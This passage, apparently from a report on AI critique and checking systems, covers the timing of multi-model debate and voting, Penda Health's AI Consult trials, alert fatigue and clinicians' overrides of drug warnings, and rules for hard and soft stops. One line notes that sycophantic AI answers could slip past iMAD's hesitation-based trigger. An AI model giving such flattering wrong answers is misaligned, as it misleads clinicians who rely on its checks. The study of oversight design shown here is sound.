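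The saving in time is less certain. Fan and colleagues list an average of 1.8 seconds per medical question for iMAD and 11.5 for constant debate. Their listed times over all six sets imply a saving of 82%, but they report 32.6% in the text. The 1.8 seconds also looks too low. A single answer took 1.4 seconds, so if 13.5% of questions went on to a debate of 11.5 seconds, the average should be about 3 seconds, which is still roughly a quarter of the time for constant debate.

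An average also understates the wait in slow cases. When a question goes to debate, the user waits for the self-critique and then the debate, about 13 seconds in total, which is longer than starting with the debate would take. A user with a hard deadline has to plan for the full 13 seconds.

iMAD's main weakness is a wrong answer that contains no hesitation. On the knowledge questions, it missed slightly more correctable errors than it caught, because wrong answers to short factual questions tended to sound fluent and sure. Sycophantic answers could easily get through in the same way. A hospital could add triggers that don't depend on the model's wording, such as an unusually high dose, or a type of patient for whom the model is known to do badly.

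### Stopping when the models agree

In a vote among three models, the third answer can't change the majority once the first two agree, so the vote can end without waiting for a slow third call. If each model independently exceeds the time limit on 5% of requests, all three answer in time in 86% of votes, but at least two do in 99%. But the third model may have been the only one with an objection, and exposing objections is much of the reason for an audit.

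Debates need a more elaborate rule, because the models may move towards agreement without reaching the same wording. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a statistical test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test compares two hypotheses as evidence comes in and stops as soon as the evidence favours one strongly enough. Here, the hypotheses are that the models have converged (H₁) and that they have not (H₀).

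After each round, a judging model gives the answers an agreement score s between 0 and 1. The designer has already used earlier debates to estimate how likely each score is under H₁, written f₁(s), and under H₀, written f₀(s). The test adds up the logarithms of their ratio over the rounds so far:

Λ = Σ ln[f₁(s) / f₀(s)]

The debate ends with agreement when Λ reaches an upper limit A, and without agreement when it falls to a lower limit B:

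A = ln[(1 − β) / α]  and  B = ln[β / (1 − α)]

In these formulas, α is the acceptable chance of wrongly declaring convergence, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. With both at 5%, A is ln 19, or 2.94, and B is −2.94. The debate therefore stops when the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

In Morandi's worked example, scores average 0.67 when the models have converged and 0.37 when they haven't. With those distributions, each score changes Λ by:

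−0.58 + 2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s)

A first-round score of 0.60 adds 0.89 to Λ, so the debate continues. If the second round scores 0.70, it adds 2.14, which brings Λ to 3.03, above the 2.94 needed to stop the debate. A first-round score of 0.85 would add 4.71 and end the debate after one round. A score of 0.20 would bring Λ to −3.93 and end the debate with the disagreement on record.

Wald's error limits assume the scores are independent, but when models read each other's answers, their scores are correlated from round to round. In Morandi's simulations, a fairly strong correlation raised the error rates to around 7%, above the 5% target.

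The real test used GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Opus also acting as the judge. Morandi used 200 questions of each kind and allowed up to eight rounds.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Model calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Three-model vote | 99.0% | 3 | 10 |
| | Five-round debate | 99.0% | 15 | 42 |
| | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4 | 12 |
| General knowledge | Three-model vote | 94.4% | 3 | 12 |
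| | Five-round debate | 93.8% | 15 | 53 |
| | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 | 116 |

On the mathematics questions, the sequential test took 71% less time than a five-round debate. Its accuracy was two points lower, which could be due to chance. On the knowledge questions, the test took more than twice as long as the debate because it ran to the eighth round almost every time.

The judge's scores explain the difference. In the knowledge debates that Morandi used to calibrate the test, agreement averaged 0.93 when the models settled on the right answer and 0.95 when they settled on a wrong one. The scores therefore gave the test no basis for stopping. A simpler rule that stopped whenever the models agreed would have saved time on these questions but accepted wrong answers as readily as right ones.

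Morandi treats the calibration as an early warning, because if the scores look the same for right and wrong answers, the designer knows before using the test that it won't save time. But the calibration sets had only 40 questions each. At an accuracy of 99%, a set that size would usually contain at most one wrong answer, so the mathematics estimates for wrong answers are probably based on very little data.

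The plain vote was faster than the other two methods and, within the margin of error, as accurate. For an urgent decision, it makes sense to start with a vote and consider a debate only if the models disagree and time remains.

### A background check in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tried several of these arrangements together in patient care. Its staff are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, and often have no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review their notes in the background. It checks clinicians' work rather than another model's, but the timing problem is the same.

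*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks the record so far each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can ignore. A serious concern opens a red warning, which she must acknowledge but can then leave her decision unchanged.

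Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians from January to April 2025, and the study covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The physicians saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping.

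Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, a difference of about 205 seconds. By then, the model answered in under three seconds on average. Visits in which it ran only a few times took about as long in both groups, and the gap grew as it ran more often. Clinicians therefore seem to have spent most of the extra time acting on the feedback, which background processing cannot reduce.

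Whether a 205-second delay is too long depends on the setting. Under the break-even rule, counting only treatment errors, the delay is justified if each second does less than about 0.035% of the harm of one such error. That seems plausible for a patient with a sore throat, but a clinician who can't make up the extra time elsewhere will see about a fifth fewer patients per shift.

In a later randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes both with and without the AI tool, with only a slight shift towards longer visits in the AI group (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when clinicians had the tool.

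Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this could be due to chance. Any benefit is probably small. There are individual successes. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that a boy she referred to a specialist after a warning "would have just gone home" otherwise.

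The two studies may differ on visit length because Penda did more to encourage use of the tool in the 2025 study, when it coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The trial added no incentives, and clinicians fully followed only about 20% of the red warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of these warnings safe and appropriate. People who act on fewer warnings also spend less time on them. OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in the analysis, while the Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

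#### Getting the timing right

Penda's early attempts give direct evidence that late corrections are hard to use. In one design, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back was awkward. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician leaves a field. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

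Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, so even a check that found nothing caused a delay.

When many clinicians used the tool at the same time, the feedback came too late, and engineers had to rebuild the software. Penda also chose a fast model over a reasoning model that might have answered difficult questions better, because clinicians needed the feedback while they could still act on it. These choices suited visits of 10 to 15 minutes, but the trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care. A three-second response might still be fast enough for those patients, but clinicians would not have 205 seconds to act on it.

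### Checks written for the time available

People need time to find, read and act on a paper checklist, even though it requires no computation. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, tested whether operating-room teams could use checklists in an emergency. Seventeen teams worked through 106 simulated crises, such as cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. Each team had the checklists for half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the rest. The teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

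These checklists remind people of known steps and contain no critique of a machine's advice, so the result is weak evidence of how well such a critique would work. It does show that people can use written help in a crisis, at least in a simulator, if it was written for that purpose.

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It came down on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds and Subsequent Ditching on the Hudson River* (2010). The crew's checklist for a failure of both engines assumed that the aircraft was at cruising altitude, where a crew has much more time.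 It had three parts, and the crew got through most of the first.

The captain had also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, without waiting for the checklist. The Board concluded that this improved the outcome because it kept the stall-protection systems working. The Board recommended a separate checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

An AI critique could likewise have a short version written for readers with little time, since cutting off a long one may remove the most important point. If a doctor has five seconds to read, the critique should contain only the objection most likely to change the treatment and the fact she can check at the bedside. The rest can stay one click away for cases that allow more time.

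## Predicting when operators will dismiss or skip a check

A critique can't correct a user's error if the user closes it unread. In the break-even example, the longest worthwhile delay fell from 22 seconds to 4.4 seconds when 80% of users skipped the critique, so a designer needs a rough estimate of what share of users will skip it. The largest body of field evidence comes from medicine, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and harmful drug interactions.

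Users override a warning when they see it and go ahead anyway, and bypass it when they switch it off, skip it or work around it. Most of the clinical figures are for overrides, because the software can log what a doctor clicks on a warning.

### How often doctors override warnings

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so a hospital can't treat the average as a forecast for its own system.

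Override rates for drug warnings in general vary too. Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders, according to HealthExec's *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*. Providers overrode 53% of the alerts, including 85% of suggestions to switch to a drug on the approved list and 77% of allergy warnings. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

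### Why an override may be right

A doctor may override a drug alert because of facts the software often lacks, such as that a patient's recorded "allergy" was only an upset stomach, or that the patient has taken both flagged drugs safely for years. HealthExec reports that about half of the overrides in Nanji and colleagues' data were appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate, even though they had picked the 62 prescribers who overrode most often. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues found that the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies they reviewed.

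Of the 158 overrides that Slight and colleagues considered inappropriate, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can kill.

Many alerts require no action. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the reviewers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. In Swedish primary care, *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one in eleven alerts medically justified action before the next regular visit.

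A doctor who dismissed every Swedish alert would be right ten times out of eleven but would miss every case that needed action. Evaluators therefore need to know how often users reject correct warnings. The available figures vary too widely to settle this, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90% in the studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed.

Measured acceptance rates also depend on the counting method, because a prescriber may close a warning and lower the dose a minute later. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, found three studies that measured acceptance in two ways. The rates were 18%, 26% and 40% when counted by clicks inside the warning, and 47%, 41% and 66% when counted by later changes in the patient's record. The second method can overcount acceptance, since the prescriber might have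 made the change anyway.

The reasons doctors give for overriding are also a poor guide. Many choose "will monitor" from a list, but Slight and colleagues, cited by Hussain and colleagues, found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of those cases.

### Overload and habit

Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, which people usually blame on the alerts' number or low relevance. Researchers have two main explanations. The overload explanation is that users receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. The desensitisation explanation is that users respond less to a warning the more often they have seen it. If overload is the cause, designers should remove useless warnings. If desensitisation is the cause, they should retire old warnings or change how they look.

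*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations, overload and desensitisation, on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex patients or more repeated alerts should have accepted fewer alerts. Desensitisation would have shown up as acceptance of a new reminder starting high and then falling.

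| Clinicians divided by | Reminders accepted, lower half | Reminders accepted, upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that repeated an earlier one | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |

After adjustment for other differences between clinicians, the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Workload made no detectable difference.

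A 30% drop is large enough to make an extra reminder counterproductive. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. One more would multiply the number of reminders by 4.2/3.2 and the acceptance rate by 0.70:

(4.2 / 3.2) × 0.70 = 0.92

Clinicians would then act on about 8% fewer reminders in total. This calculation assumes that adding reminders causes the difference between clinicians, but those who receive many reminders may have more complicated patients. Still, it's a reason to suspect that adding a check can make clinicians act on existing ones less often.

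The drug alerts are less informative because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could not fall much further. But repetition mattered here too. When a clinician had overridden a drug alert for a patient the first time, she overrode 99.9% of its repeats that year, compared with 58.4% when she had accepted it.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Only six new reminders had enough data to analyse, and acceptance fell after an early peak for just one of them, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders are weak evidence, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped reading closely before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials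 fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence for habit. It studied a single new alert in Singapore, which asked whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time. Doctors could dismiss the alert with one click, but it came back each time they opened the patient's record until someone answered it. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91% of the 66,049 alerts.

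Wang and colleagues represented the strength of a doctor's habit as a number H between 0 and 1 that changes a little after every alert:

H(t + 1) = H(t) + α × [a(t) − H(t)]

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets the step size. With α at 0.05, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to 0.40, and 60 raise it to 0.95. One proper answer then lowers it only to 0.91, so a habit formed over weeks would also take a long time to break.

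A rise of one standard deviation in H, a running record of a doctor's past dismissals, was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert. The comparison was within each doctor over time, so a doctor's general carelessness can't explain the association. But H also rises when a doctor keeps opening the chart of a patient who plainly needs the catheter and rightly dismisses the alert each time.

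Both studies found that people stop responding to a warning that keeps returning for the same patient, so they conflict less than they seem to. To avoid this, designers should keep a critique model from repeating an objection the user has already answered.

### How long people look at a warning

The doctors in Singapore spent an average of 5.9 seconds on their first catheter alert and 2.4 seconds on their 60th. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one. Interns and senior specialists were about equally quick.

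In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), 20 junior doctors in Australia described how they deal with alerts. One of them paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, which a reader can take in within three seconds at a typical speed of four words a second. At that speed, the 75-word critique in the earlier speed estimates would take about 19 seconds.

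A quick dismissal doesn't prove the doctor ignored the content. The junior doctors often recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout, and many felt they could judge it correctly at a glance. This can go wrong when alerts look alike, and one doctor mentioned that allergy and interaction warnings were easy to confuse. The fall from 5.9 to 2.4 seconds could therefore reflect learning as well as fatigue.

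Doctors seem to spend longer on alerts they open themselves. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, primary care doctors who didn't go on to the patient's record left an alert on screen for a median of 15 seconds. Doctors went straight to the record after 28% of the alerts that only gave information and 55% of those recommending a medication, though there were only 31 medication alerts. A critique that proposes an action may therefore get more of a response than one that only raises a doubt. However, these doctors chose when to look at the alerts, and someone with 60 seconds to decide can't do that.

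### Slower responses after many false alarms

Hospital monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level leaves a set range. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care, and 1.0% of those on a general ward, required action.

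The study measured how long nurses took to come to the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician there. The table groups the estimated response times by how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min |
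| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min |

These estimates come from a statistical model, and the raw times on the ward show a less even pattern. The median hardly changed between groups, at 9.8, 11.6 and 8.3 minutes, but the time by which nurses had answered three-quarters of the alarms rose from 17.8 minutes in the first group to 57.6 in the last. Needless alarms may therefore make the slowest responses much slower without changing the typical one, and a test that reports only averages would miss this.

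Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse might have been slow because a second patient needed her rather than because she had learned to distrust the alarm. Workload is a plausible explanation because a later study found that response also varied with time on shift, the severity of the patient's condition, the number of patients per nurse and fatigue (Healio, *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017).

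The nurses also had to guess what was wrong from how that patient's earlier alarms had turned out, because most alarms texted them only the room number and the word "monitor". A critique that appears on the screen as "1 concern found" would put a doctor in the same position.

Marking alarms by severity seems to help staff respond quickly to the most serious ones. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. They estimate that going from 60 alarms an hour to 120 would add about half a second for high-severity alarms and 12.5 seconds for low-severity ones. So a large number of alarms need not delay the response to the most serious ones much, as long as staff can tell which those are.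 However, these times only measure how quickly staff confirm an alarm, and they may silence one without treating the patient.

### Separating time pressure from volume and relevance

Busy periods bring more alerts, more patients and less time for each patient, so it's hard to tell which makes people dismiss a warning. Ancker and colleagues separated the number of alerts from yearly workload, but they had no data on how rushed a clinician was at a given moment. Bonafide and colleagues measured only the number of needless alarms, and Johansson and colleagues separated volume from severity but not from time pressure.

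The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed rarely blamed the total number of alerts. They complained about alerts that were repetitive, irrelevant or arrived several at a time. They complained separately about time pressure, especially on ward rounds and on after-hours shifts, when one doctor covers several wards. One doctor who was usually untroubled by alerts said that fatigue came "in waves" when tasks had built up. These findings are based on what 20 people remembered, with no record of what they clicked.

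Laboratory experiments that randomly assign timers, such as the one with alien patients, can isolate the effect of time pressure, but none of those described earlier combined time pressure with a long series of mostly irrelevant warnings. There is therefore good evidence that dismissal in the field is associated with repeated and irrelevant warnings, but weaker evidence that it is separately associated with time pressure.

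There is a simple reason to expect the two to reinforce each other. Suppose that reading a warning takes r seconds, that each second costs c, and that reading has a chance v of preventing an error with a loss of L. Reading is worthwhile if:

v × L > c × r

If each second of delay does 0.001L of harm, as in the break-even example, a ten-second warning is worth reading if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing an error. If the patient starts to deteriorate and each second does ten times as much harm, the chance has to exceed 10%. Assuming that users always act on a correct warning, the same user could sensibly read a warning that is right one time in eleven (about 9%) while the patient is stable and dismiss it once the patient is deteriorating.

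A higher dismissal rate under time pressure therefore does not prove that operators' judgement is worse. But it means that a critique model whose objections are only occasionally right may be useless in a resuscitation room even if it is useful on a ward round.

### Pop-ups and professional roles

Whether users accept a warning also depends on how it reaches them. Hussain and colleagues compared pop-ups that interrupt the prescriber with other designs, using the 22 studies that had searched patients' records for changes. Prescribers accepted 39% of the advice in pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Of the common variations, only tailoring the alert to the user's role appeared to raise acceptance. In practice, that meant sending the alert to a pharmacist, who then advised the prescriber. The other variations included marking the level of risk, offering shortcuts for corrections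 and requiring a reason for an override.

The evidence for this result is limited. It compares 15 pop-up systems with seven others, only four of which went through pharmacists. Those four dealt with subjects such as antibiotics and doses for patients with poor kidney function, and doctors may accept more advice on these subjects however it reaches them. Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts, give advice more politely than pop-up alerts do, and leave the doctor free to concentrate on the patient.

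In an emergency, a human filter depends on someone being free to answer, as does the call to the lawyer in the targeting example. A hospital could use it for urgent decisions only if the pharmacist were already in the room.

The users in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* found pop-ups annoying but acknowledged that people often don't notice less intrusive displays. They suggested adding an occasional, well-timed pop-up when too few people respond to the less intrusive version. If a decision is due in one minute, there may be no time to wait and see whether the user notices.

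### Whether waiting changes trust

Users might dismiss a slow check before reading it if they take the delay as a sign of poor quality. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested this in seven studies with 1,928 participants. In two of them, people imagined having to predict students' success or a company's sales, and received predictions from either a colleague or an algorithm. Some predictions were described as immediate and others as coming "after a long pause".

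People rated slow predictions from the algorithm as less accurate than fast ones, but rated slow predictions from the colleague as more accurate. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people read a long pause as effort in both cases, but think prediction is easy for an algorithm and so don't take its effort as a sign of quality. The loss of trust was small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations in the two studies. In another of the seven studies, which used sports predictions and real rewards, people were more willing to rely on fast algorithmic predictions than on slow ones.

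*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. In the experiment, 240 people completed writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o, which started to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

| Rating out of 7 | 2 s | 9 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

Participants also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. The wait had no detectable effect on trust or on how many prompts people wrote. Among the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% thought the AI was deliberating, and 14% suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits.

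Differences between the experiments could explain the results. Each person in Tan and colleagues' experiment experienced only one waiting time, while participants in the first two Efendić studies saw fast and slow predictions side by side. Efendić and colleagues report that speed mattered less for algorithms when people had nothing to compare it with, and that slow predictions lost credibility as people gained experience with the algorithm. People may also think writing and giving advice are harder for a machine than forecasting sales, so a pause seems appropriate.

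An operator who uses a critique model every day will see both fast and slow answers, which is closer to the experiments where slowness reduced trust. If the slow critiques are the valuable ones, as the slow answers were in the laboratory-sample experiment, operators who distrust unusually slow critiques could discount the ones that would help them, though nobody has tested this.

We can't learn much about urgent decisions from either experiment. Tan and colleagues' participants felt little time pressure and took 25 minutes in total, and the people judging student success read about delays without having to wait. Neither experiment measured whether people skip a check because it is slow. The more direct danger is that the user finishes before the advice arrives, as often happened in the trauma experiment, where participants bypassed the advice without deciding to.

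### Conditions that predict dismissal and bypass

People also bypass warnings deliberately. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review, describes hospitals where staff disabled or avoided alarms because experience had shown that nurses couldn't sustain the load. Of the 48 reviewed studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Hussain and colleagues cite a 1997 plane crash in which air traffic controllers had disabled a low-altitude alarm because it often gave false alarms. Disabling an alarm does more harm than overriding false alarms one at a time, because it also blocks the correct warnings.

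The junior doctors also paid less attention to alerts sent to a whole team, because each could assume that someone else would respond. They clicked through warnings about drugs a senior colleague had told them to prescribe. New doctors learned from watching others, and one recalled colleagues complaining about an alert as they dismissed it. Analysts may be just as likely to dismiss a critique if they have no power to change the plan.

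The table lists the best-supported conditions. Most of the evidence is about overrides, so using it to predict bypass assumes that people eventually avoid the warnings they have learned to dismiss.

| Condition | Evidence | Example with a critique model |
|---|---|---|
| Most warnings lead to nothing | Slower nurses in Bonafide and colleagues; disabled alarms in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* | It objects to many sound plans |
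| The same warning returns | Repeated alerts in Ancker and colleagues and Wang and colleagues | It repeats an objection after each small revision |
| Several warnings arrive together | Reminders per visit in Ancker and colleagues | Every model in an audit adds its own list of doubts |
| The user has little time | Interviews by Newton and colleagues | A 75-word critique appears with 15 seconds left |
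| Someone else seems responsible | Interviews by Newton and colleagues | The critique goes to the whole staff |
| The warning is easy to miss | Users' comments in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* | It sits in a side panel |

### From drug warnings to AI-written critiques

Most drug alerts come from fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs that shouldn't be combined. A language model can read the patient's notes and flag a combination only when it is dangerous for that patient. That should remove many of the irrelevant warnings that lead to high override rates.

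However, operators may dismiss even relevant warnings. In the randomised Penda trial, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red warnings that experts reviewed, even though nearly all were appropriate. This is the closest field evidence on AI-written critiques, and it is similar to how clinicians respond to drug alerts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Penda figure excludes warnings that clinicians followed only in part.

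The wording of a critique changes from case to case, so users can't recognise it at a glance as they do a familiar pop-up. That may make them less likely to dismiss it automatically, but it also makes each critique more work to read. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that alerts that took a lot of effort to interpret were the most tiring, and some had started dismissing them quickly to avoid that effort.

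Users may also accept critiques too readily. Newton and colleagues suggest that doctors in a hurry might accept AI-based alerts automatically because those alerts are usually right, though the study's participants had apparently used only rule-based ones. If doctors do this, a low override rate would not show that they were thinking about the critiques. Override rates for drug alerts don't help predict this problem, since doctors have had little reason to trust those alerts too much.

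The share of correct objections will also change over time. Suppose that a critique model objects to half of all wrong plans and to 10% of right ones. If 10% of plans are wrong, it objects to five wrong plans and nine right ones in every hundred, so 36% of its objections are correct. If a better main model then reduces the share of wrong plans to 2%, the critique model objects to one wrong plan and 9.8 right ones. Only 9% of its objections are now correct, about the same as for the Swedish drug alerts. These figures are invented, but the share of correct objections will fall whenever the main model makes fewer errors and the critique model objects to right and wrong plans at the same rates as before. An upgrade to the main model could therefore lead users to dismiss critiques they used to read, even though the critique model hasn't become worse.

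## Setting the rules for overriding a check

Some users will dismiss a correct critique however well it is written, so a designer has to decide how easy dismissing it should be. A hard stop blocks the action until the user changes the plan or someone else releases it. A soft stop interrupts the user but lets them continue, though some systems require them to give a reason first. An emergency override lets the user go ahead immediately, and a colleague reviews the case later. A passive notice appears on the screen without interrupting the user.

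| Rule | Time it costs | What it can prevent | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | None, unless the user reads it | Errors by users who happen to look | They don't notice it |
| Soft stop | A few seconds | Slips that the user recognises at once | They click through |
| Soft stop with a reason | The same, plus choosing or typing | Some thoughtless dismissals | They pick the first reason on the list |
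| Emergency override with later review | A click now, and a reviewer's time afterwards | Casual use, if people expect the review | They treat routine cases as emergencies |
| Hard stop | However long a release takes | The action itself | They phone the order in, or enter whatever unlocks it |

Requiring a reason is probably the weakest of these for urgent work. Doctors who chose "will monitor" often left no sign that they had monitored the patient, and in *AI Watchdog* requiring a reply worked no better than a warning people could dismiss. A hospital can use recorded reasons to find objections that are repeatedly wrong, but it could collect those reasons after the emergency.

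### A near-hard stop in Philadelphia

The hard stop is the only rule in the table that doesn't depend on the user's attention. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested one at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It applied to orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

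*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial in which the ordering software blocked the order instead. The trial randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to the new alert or to the usual phone call. The alert displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. It was only "nearly" hard because the clinician could get past it by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

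| | Near-hard stop | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered an alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The odds of reordering were 88% lower with the stop, after adjustment for clinician type and repeated alerts to the same clinician. Few interruptive alerts have changed prescribing that much.

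The trial was due to last seven months, but the university's review board ended it after six, according to Penn Medicine, because four patients in the alert group had gone without a drug they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received the preventive dose. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. In the records, the investigators found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had hesitated to approve the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

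It is hard to say whether the board was right to end the trial. At the control group's rate, 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, so the stop produced about 85 more desired responses, or 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed or missed. But each patient set off almost four alerts on average, and most people who take both drugs for a short time presumably don't have a serious bleed. Strom and Schinnar say that weighing the benefit against the harm would require the records of the patients who went on to receive both drugs.

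The length of the delays matters more for the design of a check. A phone call to the pharmacy takes minutes, yet these patients waited for days. The most likely explanation is that the software rejected the order and nothing reminded anyone that the patient still needed treatment. If so, a designer can avoid much of the harm by keeping a blocked order open, assigning it to a named person and sending a second alert if nobody resolves it. The investigators found these cases only because they looked for them every month, and a hospital that counted only dangerous combinations would have recorded the check as a success.

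The stop also did not always keep clinicians from ordering the drug. They reordered it within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts, but gave the pneumonia reason for only seven. Some of the 83 may have been harmless, since a doctor who stopped the antibiotic as instructed and then reordered warfarin would seem to be counted as a failure of the alert. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end.

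### An override at Vanderbilt

In December 2017 a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center died because a safeguard was too easy to get past. A doctor had ordered Versed, a sedative, to calm the 75-year-old woman before a scan. The hospital kept drugs in an electronic cabinet that normally released only those on the patient's list. The nurse couldn't find Versed because the cabinet used its generic name, midazolam. She switched to the override, typed "VE" and took the first match, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The vial's cap carried a warning that it contained a paralysing agent. She injected the drug and left, and the patient died the next day.

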